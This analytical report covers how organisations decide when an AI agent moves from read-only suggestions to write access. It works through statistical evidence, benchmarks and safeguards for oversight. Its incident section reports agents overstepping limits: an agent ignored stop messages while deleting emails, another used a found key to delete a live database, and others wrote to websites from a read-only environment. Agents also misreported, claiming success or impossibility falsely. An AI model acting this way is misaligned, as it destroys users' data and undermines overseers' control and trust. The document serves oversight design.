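People don't necessarily make up for such mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction barely improved the results.

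Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a live trial in which an agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Some of the disagreements may be matters of judgement, but a 9% disagreement rate is high for an agent that is supposed to renew prescriptions on its own.

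The count of 250 is also hard to interpret without knowing what it covers. If the 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, that is little more than one patient per drug. Fortune (2026) reports a different requirement of 250 reviewed renewals for each category of medication, which would provide much stronger evidence about each category.

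## Promotion rules that organisations have published

The 250 reviews in Utah's prescription trial are more than most published promotion rules require. Rules that give a count usually set it between 30 and 100, and their publishers rarely explain how they chose it. The relevant count is the number an agent must reach before it first makes a change that no person has approved. Some rules have other promotions before that point.

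### A score over 50 actions

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post by Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives one of the most specific rules. AWS sells the tools that the post recommends. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score and efficiency 15%. Safety (staying within limits), consistency (using tools predictably) and compliance (reasoning before acting and following guardrails) make up 20% each.

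| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Anything, with an audit afterwards |

Under AWS's rules, every agent starts on probation, however well it did in testing. To move up, it has to stay above the entry score for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its score reaches the bottom of its tier, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the software detects an attempt to plant instructions in what it reads. The separate minimum prevents high scores elsewhere from offsetting dangerous behaviour, but AWS doesn't disclose its value. If staff reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed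 70.

The rule doesn't require 50 correct actions in a row, and even that record would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 5.8%. If accuracy is the share of tasks an agent gets right, an agent that got every task wrong but earned full marks on the other four measures would score 75, and it needs only 46 to get write access. An agent with full marks on the other measures could reach the top tier while getting seven of 50 tasks wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 25%.

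A rolling window lets a weak agent keep trying, as does a count that restarts after every error. Even if the shop required 50 correct actions in a row, an agent with a 10% error rate would achieve this after about 1,900 actions on average, or roughly a week of tickets. Errors also drop out of the record quickly. If the shop's 2,000 tickets arrive over a 40-hour week, the last 50 cover one hour.

AWS offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template and gives no evidence for the 50. Its formal guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, instead has teams sort actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those a person must approve. The agent's record doesn't affect this sorting, so even an excellent record wouldn't let it make an irreversible change alone.

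### Thirty, fifty and a hundred decisions

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) sets three promotion thresholds for agents that help test and release software. An agent that only makes recommendations must be right 85% of the time over 30 decisions before it may propose actions for people to approve. It then needs 90% agreement with its approvers over 50 actions before it may take some actions alone, such as undoing a release that receives at most 20% of traffic. For full autonomy, it needs a 95% success rate over 100 releases and no policy violations.

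| Stage the agent leaves | Weakest record that passes | Observed error rate | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 26 right out of 30 | 13.3% | 28% |
| Every action approved | 45 right out of 50 | 10% | 20% |
| Limited autonomy | 95 right out of 100 | 5% | 10% |

If an agent gets 26 out of 30 right, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 69% to 96%. An agent with 75% accuracy has about a 10% chance of passing the first test, and one with 85% accuracy has about a 52% chance. Mistakes in the first test do little harm, because people still approve every action at the next stage. The second test matters more, and an agent with 80% accuracy still has about a 5% chance of passing it.

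Baqar and colleagues give no reason for their counts. In their case study, the agent moved up on a schedule of two weeks of recommendations, two weeks of approved actions and four weeks of limited autonomy. They describe the results as anonymised or simulated. People overrode 12.6% of the agent's decisions according to the table and 14.3% according to the text. Both figures exceed the 10% that the second test allows, but they may cover all eight weeks rather than just the period before that promotion.

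Agreement with approvers is also a weaker measure than accuracy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) examines a practitioner's proposal to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and finds no measurements to support the cutoff. Counting only unchanged approvals is important, though, because if the shop's staff approve every refund but first correct the amount on one in ten, the overall approval rate is 100%, yet an agent acting alone would get one refund in ten wrong.

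The book recommends a separate record for each kind of action, because hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that an agent can change passwords safely. A team should first decide how large an increase in failures would change its decision, then calculate how many observations it needs to detect an increase of that size. For rare and serious failures, it may need more observations than it will ever collect.

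Some software gives an agent more freedom on much less evidence. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a tool that uses a developer's approvals to learn how often a programming agent should ask for permission. In one test, a simulated developer approved 19 of 20 decisions, so the tool dropped a checkpoint for low-risk plans. One rejection in 20 is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 22%. The tool kept the checkpoint for security-sensitive files regardless of the approval rate.

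### Corrections that have to become rarer

Weber and Taneja require an agent's correction rate to fall before promotion, which they measure by comparing equal batches of its outputs. The rate must be below a cutoff and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the team has a reliable automatic scorer, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion. Software demotes the agent if its correction rate exceeds a second cutoff or its work becomes too different from what it has seen before.

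The rule was published without values for the batch size or the cutoffs, so nobody can calculate which error rates it excludes. An agent can leave the observe-only stage with only a person's authorisation after an unspecified number of sessions, though people still review everything it produces at the next stage.

Requiring improvement penalises agents that are already good. An agent that needed no corrections three batches ago can't do better than that, so it fails. With batches of 50, an agent with a steady 1% correction rate passes this part of the test only about 27% of the time, while one with a steady 10% rate passes about 43% of the time. The cutoff should stop the second agent, but the comparison needlessly delays the first. Requiring a low, stable rate would make more sense.

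### Rules that leave the number open

GitHub leaves each team to decide when to trust an agent with write access to the live system. It advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it, rather than reconstruct it from logs later. It also advises them to record who or what made any correction, since an edit by another automated process doesn't prove that the agent was wrong.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed common format for recording work that people and agents share, lists the evidence a team should collect, including overrides, incidents and how stable performance is across shifts. It leaves the thresholds to each field, which is reasonable because an insurer and a support desk tolerate different amounts of error. But both would use the same arithmetic to turn that tolerance into a required number of observed interactions, so a protocol could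 at least make teams write their tolerance down. AWS guidance warns that approvers make inconsistent decisions when nobody has specified what an agent must do to pass.

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft's cloud business, describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. The agents are promoted after meeting thresholds for success rate, repair time, wrong or unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides over a minimum period, but Malik doesn't give the thresholds or the period. The agents resolved over 90% of well-understood incidents without people and made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases. Without the number of cases, readers can't calculate an upper bound on the error rate from these percentages.

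NeuBird's *An open standard* also sets an accuracy threshold without a minimum number of cases. NeuBird sells agents for IT operations. To move up, an agent must find the causes of faults with over 94% accuracy, and it must have automatic rollback and limits on the damage it can do. An agent that gets 16 of 17 cases right meets the accuracy threshold, but its true error rate could be as high as 25% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). For an agent that gets 941 of 1,000 right, the bound is 7.3%.

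In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026), both of Intel, propose that independent checks should back at least 95% of programming agents' claims to have finished a task before the agents may run sessions that build on one another's work. In 45 sessions by one developer, checks backed only 136 of 322 such claims (42.2%). The true share may be lower, because the prototype recorded whether a check had run but not whether the work had passed.

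*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help run scientific computing jobs. They can read data and edit files in a user's own folders without asking, but a person approves every job submission. The team has decided that it doesn't yet have enough evidence to give the agents more autonomy, so it is recording failures and feedback to find out whether an agent could, for example, reliably resubmit a repaired job without human correction.

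### Weeks instead of interactions

Several rules set a minimum period. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ranks agents from Intern to Principal. *Perspective*, a web page summarising the ranks, gives minimums of two weeks as a read-only Intern, four weeks as a Junior with over 95% of recommendations accepted, and eight weeks as a Senior with no critical incidents. A Senior acts within limits and tells people afterwards, so an agent could be making changes without prior approval after six weeks. The agent must also pass gates for security, business value and governance sign-off, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*.

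*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) requires an agent to spend at least three work cycles assisting people, five producing work that people review in full, and eight producing work of which people review only a sample. At each stage, the agent must keep its error rate below a limit and make no critical errors. Bara describes these numbers as reasoned estimates that still need calibration.

The same period of time can be a lax requirement for one team and a far stricter one than necessary for another, because their volumes of work differ. In Bara's example, the agent writes three pieces of interface code in each two-week cycle. Five cycles produce 15 pieces, and even if all of them were right, error rates of up to 18% could not be ruled out. In the same ten weeks, the shop's agent would process 20,000 tickets. If staff judged them all and found no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.015%.

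*Perspective*'s 95% acceptance rate has a similar weakness. If a Junior agent made 20 recommendations in four weeks, people would need to accept all of them, and the upper 95% confidence bound on its rejection rate would still be 14%.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that, after a quarter without an incident, reviews an agent's permission to update software components. If the agent made one update a week, 13 clean updates would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 21%, even if someone had checked every one.

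Minimum periods make it more likely that an agent meets unusual cases. Core dna, which sells e-commerce software, says that before an agent gets write access, it must produce plans that a person would approve, on representative tasks and for long enough that unusual cases come up. Its first writes should be reversible. Core dna doesn't give a number of tasks or a length of time.

### Taking permission away

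Most of these rules make demotion faster than promotion, which makes sense if a wrong promotion does more harm than a delay. In Bara's rule, any team member can demote an agent without asking, and a critical error demotes it at once. In the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, a significant incident demotes the agent automatically. Malik's system lowers an agent's permissions only for the kind of incident where its failures have increased, unless failures rise across all kinds. The shop could similarly stop the agent from issuing refunds but still let it file tickets.

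A team can demote an agent quickly only if somebody notices its errors. Bara recommends that teams without earlier data start by checking 20% of unreviewed output. If the shop's agent began making severe errors on 1% of tickets, staff who checked 20% of them would catch the first error after an average of about 500 tickets, when the agent would have made about five errors. If they checked only 5%, they would catch the first after about 2,000 tickets and 20 errors.

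A demotion also has to apply to work already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent whose order is still queued when the agent's limit falls. The system should reject the order because it was approved before the change. The shop's payment system should do the same with queued refunds.

The restriction also has to work in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an approval queue that appeared to hold actions for a person to review, but some could bypass it when a component was missing. AWS checks permissions at a separate gateway so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own software. An emergency stop at the gateway typically takes effect within seconds.

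### The rules compared

The table lists the conditions under which each rule first allows changes without human approval. The last column gives 95% upper bounds for the weakest record that meets those conditions, or for the example stated.

| Rule | Interactions or time | Measure | Who decides | How permission is withdrawn | Error rates left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Rolling window of 50 actions | Weighted score of 46 out of 100 | Software, with staff rejections lowering the score | Immediately, by software | Up to 5.8% if all 50 are right, but the rule allows many errors |
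| Baqar and colleagues | 50 actions, after 30 decisions | 90% agreement with approvers | Expert review and automated tests | Kill switch | Up to 20% |
| Weber and Taneja | Batches of unstated size | Correction rate low and falling | A person, once the record qualifies | Automatically | Depends on the missing values |
| GitHub | No minimum | Review of previews and, if needed, test writes | The team | No rule given | Can't be calculated |
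| Malik | Minimum period, not stated | Five performance measures | Software | Automatically, by kind of incident | Can't be calculated |
| Bara | Five cycles, after three | Error rate below a limit, no critical errors | The team | Immediately, by any member | Up to 18% for 15 correct outputs |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Four weeks, after two | Over 95% of recommendations accepted | Governance sign-off, with other gates | Automatically after a significant incident | Up to 14% for 20 accepted out of 20 |

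None of these rules comes with measurements that support its number. Pheo's proposed runs of 29, 59 and 149 approvals at least follow from stated tolerances, although choosing a tolerance is still a judgement.

### Whether official bodies set a number

None of these rules takes its number from a law or an official standard. According to Khan and Kumar's summary, NIST's risk framework calls for measurable and documented risk management, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers monitoring and internal audits, and the EU's AI Act requires logs and effective human oversight for high-risk systems. The summary contains no minimum number of interactions for any of the three. Weber and Taneja describe Singapore's framework for AI agents as high-level, and the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners doesn't give a number either.

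The summaries may omit a figure that appears in an annex or in the rules for a particular industry. Utah's prescription trial shows that it is possible to set a required number of cases when the task is narrow. If physicians had agreed with the agent on all 250 patients, the upper bound on its error rate would have been 1.2%.

### What people do without a rule

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong.

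*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, interprets the gradual increase as growing trust. It adds that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to match their existing preferences. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions. There is no typical number of sessions after which users grant full freedom. Many new users do so with hardly any record to go on, and many experienced users never do.

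Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans. Approval of a plan may therefore be better evidence of an agent's judgement than approval of a single step.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, 50 approvals with no error found would still be consistent with a true error rate as high as 43%. The shop's reviewers may do better or worse, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and spotting a dangerous command differs from spotting a misfiled ticket.

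Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. In its test, the check blocked 89% of the same commands. New users can now start with write access without a trial, because the protection comes from checking each action rather than from the agent's record with that user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. This fallback is odd given how the testers did, though people may pay more attention to a request that follows several blocks.

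### When a small number is enough

A small fixed number of tickets is easiest to defend when the agent's first write action can do little harm. The shop can review 50 tickets in under an hour, so its staff can repeat the test for every new version of the agent. Requiring 50 tickets without an error also reliably stops a bad agent, since one with a 20% error rate has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of passing on a single attempt.

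Suppose an agent passes with a true error rate of 5.8%. If it only sets categories, colleagues will have to forward about 116 miscategorised tickets a week. Staff who keep checking 20% of its work will review 400 tickets in the first week and find about 23 errors, if they notice them all, and can then withdraw the permission. Because this checking continues after the promotion, the decision to promote doesn't have to rest on certainty from the first 50 tickets.

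This argument fails if staff stop checking or can't undo the harm. Staff can change a ticket's category in seconds, but a customer whose kettle smells of burning may keep using it while the ticket sits in the delivery queue. At the same error rate, 23 of 400 refunds a month would be wrong, and the finance department would accept only four. A single number for every permission hides this difference. AWS, for example, uses the same 50-action window for an agent's first write access as for full access.

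Requiring only a small number of checks also saves less time than it seems to when work is plentiful. The shop would need about four more hours to check 299 tickets instead of 50. But Bara's example team, with three pieces of code per cycle, would need nearly four years to collect 299. A team like that has to rely on a small number, so it should keep reviewing each change or make sure it can undo changes.

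## Whether a good read-only record predicts safe writing

Suppose the shop's staff check 299 suggested refunds and find no errors. That puts an upper bound of 1% on how often the agent suggests the wrong refund. The finance department instead needs to know how often the agent will issue the wrong refund once nobody checks its suggestions first.

Let r be the share of wrong suggestions, and let a be the share of correct decisions that the agent then carries out wrongly. If a wrong decision never comes right by luck, the share of wrong refunds is

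w = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − a),

which is close to r + a when both are small. The read-only trial limits r but supplies no data on a. If r is 1% and a is 3%, about 4% of refunds go wrong, or 16 a month out of 400 instead of four. A longer trial would lower the bound on r without affecting a.

### Errors that exist only in acting

Suppose a customer has two open orders, one for a kettle and one for a toaster, and the agent correctly suggests refunding £45 for the kettle. With write access, the agent must submit the refund itself, and it might enter the toaster's order number. Or it might choose the right order but enter 45 in a field that expects pence, so the customer gets 45p. Neither mistake can show up while the agent is read-only, because staff read its suggestion and fill in the form themselves.

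Other errors can only happen when a system responds to something the agent writes. The payment system might reject a refund, and the agent might still tell the customer that the money is on its way. Or the refund might go through but the confirmation get lost, so the agent sends it again and refunds the customer twice. Neither error can happen in a read-only trial, because the agent never sends a payment.

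Errors can also add up over the steps of a task. If a refund takes six steps, from finding the customer to writing the confirmation email, and each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 6% of refunds will contain at least one error. An early mistake can also become harder for the agent to detect. Once it has written "refund issued" in the customer's record, it will find that note the next time it looks, even if no money moved. A read-only trial can't reveal this problem because staff write the notes.

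Some conditions arise only once the agent has write access. Customers reply to the emails it sends, and some replies will be unlike anything in the trial. Fraudsters have little to gain from tricking an agent that can only make suggestions, but they have more to gain once it can pay them.

### Agents scored on both diagnosis and repair

Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs. The most direct comparisons come from site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), where an engineer can find the cause of a fault just by reading but has to change something to repair it.

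AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025, cause faults in a running system and test whether agents can deal with them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither is a good guide to whether agents that diagnose faults well also repair them well. AIOpsLab splits each fault into four tasks and scores them independently, so it doesn't test whether an agent can act on its own diagnosis. In ITBench, a program that keeps restarting parts of the system can clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

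SREGym has 90 problems, 34 of them taken from those two benchmarks. The agent submits a diagnosis, then attempts a repair without being told whether the diagnosis was right. A language model grades the diagnosis against a nine-question checklist, and in a test 95 of its 100 verdicts matched a human expert's. After the attempted repair, software checks whether the system has recovered. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem.

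| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Repaired after a right diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89% | 62% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 68% | 22% |

A company that chose between Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 on their diagnoses would pick Codex, which was worse at repairs. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's success to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again, which a read-only trial wouldn't test. (Several of them also helped build Stratus.)

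Agents were more likely to repair a problem when they had diagnosed it correctly. The correlation between a correct diagnosis and a successful repair, calculated from these figures, is between 0.3 and 0.5 for each agent, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always go together. Some of that correlation probably comes from easy problems, on which agents tend to get both right. Even after a correct diagnosis, between 11% and 32% of repairs failed.

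The table covers runs without distractions. Clark and colleagues also ran the agents with brief, unrelated disturbances in the system, such as a component that crashed and restarted. In these runs, the diagnosis rates of Claude Code and Stratus, both using Sonnet 4.6, each fell by ten percentage points. Despite this equal drop, Claude Code's repair rate hardly changed, at 76.3%, while Stratus's fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

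Repairs were much rarer in a more demanding test. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) caused about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and started each agent every two minutes to deal with whatever it found. They tested nine methods with two language models each, plus a simple fixed-rule program. The best combination correctly located 49% of faults but repaired only 1.7%. The highest repair rate was 2.4%, achieved by the fixed-rule program.

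The repair scores partly measure speed, because each fault disappeared by itself after 4 to 12 minutes and later repairs didn't count. In one run, Claude Code identified the faulty service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety controls rejected. When it chose the right remedy, the fault had only two minutes left, which wasn't enough. One agent also did better with fewer faults, fully handling 16.7% of them in runs with five faults and none in the full test, though the shorter runs differed in other ways too.

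Tian and colleagues also measured how much slow or failed service users experienced, compared with a run in which no action was taken. In seven of the 19 combinations, users were worse off with the agent. The worst result, 50% more disruption, came from a method that had located 40% of the faults. The best, 23% less disruption, came from one that had located 3%. Across all 19, the correlation between faults located and disruption was about 0.1. Results from live systems vary between runs, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign in these results that better diagnosis led to less disruption.

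Some of the bad actions had the wrong target. In one common design, where the agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, 22% of actions with one model and 35% with the other targeted services the fault couldn't have reached. But the method that caused the most disruption went outside the services affected by the fault in only 1.5% of its actions, so most of its harm must have had another cause.

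This is weak evidence about agents on a support desk. The two 2026 benchmarks share two authors, and all four benchmarks test agents on artificial faults in cloud software, where an agent can often see whether a repair has worked. None follows an agent from a read-only trial into live work, so they can't measure how well a clean trial predicts safe writing.

### What a read-only log would have shown in four incidents

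These four incidents can show whether a read-only log would have contained any warning, but not how often writes fail, because people report incidents when something has gone badly wrong.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval. It began deleting them instead and ignored messages telling it to stop. Yue wrote in posts reproduced by Willison (2026) that the instruction "has been working well for my toy inbox". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the tests had gone well for weeks before the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that the tests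 had earned Yue's trust.

Yue's screenshots show the commands and the ignored messages. Yue says the instruction to wait was lost when the software compressed the earlier conversation, which it had to do because the real inbox was so large. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, no number of good suggestions on the small inbox would have revealed the problem.

The tests weren't read-only, because only an instruction stopped the agent from deleting emails. If Yue had first tried the real inbox with an account that couldn't delete anything, the agent would presumably have tried the same deletions, and the mail system would have refused them. Yue could then have seen the problem in a log of refused actions before losing any email. The shop should also keep such a log, and treat any attempt to issue a refund during the read-only trial as a severe error.

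The second case involves PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request, which deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds.

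Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the key, and says that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane writes that every Railway key gave full access, but Abdelwahab writes that keys with narrower access existed and that the website didn't make the choice obvious. The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to the test environment, but a language model can give a convincing explanation that isn't the real cause.

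A log of the agent's conclusions would probably have shown a correctly identified login problem, while a log of every file it opened might have shown it looking for keys. The more basic problem is that an agent that can read a powerful key and send web requests already has write access, whatever its official permissions. Before the trial, the shop should therefore search everything the agent can read for passwords and keys.

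In July 2025, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a computer, to move some files into a new folder. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reconstructs what happened from the transcript. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent moved the files one by one as if the folder existed. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves overwrote all but one of the files. The user has since deleted the original post, as ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* notes, but Slashdot quotes the agent's later review of its commands, which points to the same failed step.

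A read-only log would have shown only a sensible plan for moving the files, because the commands would never have run and so couldn't have failed. The agent's final check correctly found the old folder empty, but it would have been empty whether the files had moved or disappeared. The agent needed to check the new folder to tell which had happened. After a refund, the shop's agent should similarly check the payment system, because the ticket may be marked "refunded" even if the payment failed. The shop can test part of this without write access by giving the agent records of past payments, some of which failed, and asking which customers still need their money.

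In 2026, OpenAI's agents changed web pages during tasks that should have involved only reading. OpenAI confirmed that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" in a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The agents were retrieving information in an environment intended to let them read the internet but not write to it, according to outside researchers cited in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The researchers attribute more than 15,000 edits on one German-language programming wiki to the agents (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), but OpenAI's statement doesn't give a number.

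A log of the agents' answers might not have included any sign of this, but a log of every web request would have. The shop could have a milder version of the same problem, because some emails contain links that cancel an order or confirm a delivery as soon as someone opens them. An agent that opens links to read them can therefore change things by accident. Staff should either block such links or check a sample of the agent's web requests as well as its summaries.

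### Why the reading record still counts

In two of these incidents, the agent seems to have got a fact wrong before it did harm. By its own later account, PocketOS's agent was wrong about which environment the volume belonged to. Gemini CLI was wrong about whether a folder existed. If wrong writes often begin with such errors, an agent that reads accurately should make fewer of them.

The SREGym figures give a rough idea of how often that happens. Depending on the agent, between 51% and 78% of failed repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis didn't necessarily cause the failure, since some problems were both hard to diagnose and hard to repair. Still, a company that rejected agents with poor diagnoses would have avoided some of the agents that were worst at repairs. The other 22% to 49% of failures followed a correct diagnosis, so better diagnosis alone wouldn't have prevented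 them.

Agents also spend most of their actions reading when their task is a repair. Clark and colleagues found that 60% to 72% of the agents' actions were commands that only read the state of the system, and that the agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before they first tried to change anything.

A bad reading record is probably more informative for the shop than it was in the benchmark. SREGym's agents often succeeded after a wrong diagnosis because they could see that the fault persisted and try something else. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. The shop's agent wouldn't get that warning if it refunded the wrong customer, who may well keep quiet about the money. An agent that suggests the wrong refund 5% of the time will therefore issue the wrong refund at least about 5% of the time. The shop can refuse write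 access because of a poor record alone, but it still needs evidence about a before granting access to an agent with a good one.

### Recording proposed actions in full

The easiest way to get some of that evidence is to record more during the read-only trial. Besides suggesting a refund for the kettle, the agent can write out the exact request it would send, including the order number, the amount in pence and the text of the email. Software can compare the order number and amount with what staff entered, and staff can judge the email. If the shop counts a suggestion as correct only when every part is right, r will include wrong targets and wrong amounts.

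Bilal and colleagues likewise separate permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. A team can keep that separation after the trial by having software hold each proposed write until someone approves it. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes a personal assistant that works this way. Its software treats every tool as able to make changes unless the tool is labeled read-only. Once Lambert approves a write, the software carries out exactly the request Lambert saw. The approval process has a ten-minute limit. The shop would need one too, because a colleague might issue the same refund while the agent's request is waiting.

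Lambert thinks such a control would have stopped the deletions both at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox. It would very likely have stopped Yue's agent, because anyone reading its commands could see that they deleted emails. It might not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a person asked to approve it might have made the same wrong guess as the agent.

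The log should therefore describe, in words a reviewer can judge, what each action would do. For example, "Refund £45 for the kettle in order 1182, which already has one refund" is more useful than two numbers. Railway's dashboard similarly lists a user's changes to a project before they take effect.

A log of proposals shows little about what the agent would do after its first write. Its next step depends on how the system responds, and in a read-only trial there is no write for the system to respond to. If every refund in the log is recorded as successful, the trial leaves out failed writes, the situation in which Gemini CLI lost the files.

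### Trial runs on a copy

To test the later steps, the shop can let the agent issue refunds in a copy of its order and payment systems, which GitHub calls shadow evaluation. DAPLab recommends giving agents separate branches of a database, where they can try consequential actions without affecting the original. But it also says its tests show that current systems handle such branching badly, so a small company may have to use an ordinary test copy instead.

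Running normal tickets on the copy won't produce many failures. If the payment system times out once in 500 refunds, a trial of 299 refunds will average 0.6 timeouts, so the shop should cause timeouts deliberately. It could make 59 test payments time out, half of them before the money moves and half afterwards, and check that each case ends with exactly one refund. If all 59 do, the shop has ruled out a 5% rate of mishandled timeouts. With one timeout in 500 refunds, even a 5% rate would add only 0.01 percentage points to the share of wrong refunds. Software can count the refunds, so this test takes almost no reviewing time.

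A copy is useful only if it resembles the live system in the ways that matter. Yue's small inbox was in effect a test copy, but it lacked the size that seems to have caused the failure. The shop's copy should therefore include its longest threads and customers with hundreds of orders.

The copy must also be separate from the live system. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database. Two routes into the same system can also have different rules. At the time, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but the agent's direct request took effect immediately. A team that had tested deletions only through the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that it could undo the agent's deletions. The shop's agent should use the same route in the trial that it will use later.

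### A few reversible writes

A test copy can't include real customers who reply, complain or try to cheat, so some errors will appear only in live work. The shop can limit the harm by making the first live writes few and easy to reverse. For example, the payment system might hold the agent's refunds for two days while staff check every one. Railway made a similar change after the PocketOS incident, and now keeps everything that users delete, by any method, for 48 hours.

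These held refunds measure w directly, so the shop doesn't need separate estimates of r and a. A clean run of 299, which takes about three weeks, puts the rate of wrong refunds at no more than 1%, at least for errors that staff can see within two days. If the agent's true error rate were 5%, staff would find the first wrong refund after an average of 20 and could cancel it before any money left. The read-only record then only has to justify starting this test, which is much easier than justifying unchecked refunds.

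The shop should test its undo procedure before the first live write, and shouldn't rely on the agent to say whether it works. In another incident in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's database and said that restoring it was impossible. The user tried anyway and got the data back. Vanlightly argues that an agent that has lost track of a system's real state may do more damage by trying to repair it. The shop can instead log every operation before it runs and keep backups that the agent can't alter, so that people can do the repair.

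Vanlightly also points out that some actions can't be undone, such as an email that the wrong person has read. The shop could hold emails for an hour, but it couldn't take back a wrong one after that. It might reasonably let the agent issue held refunds before letting it write to customers in its own words, even though refunds look like the more serious permission.
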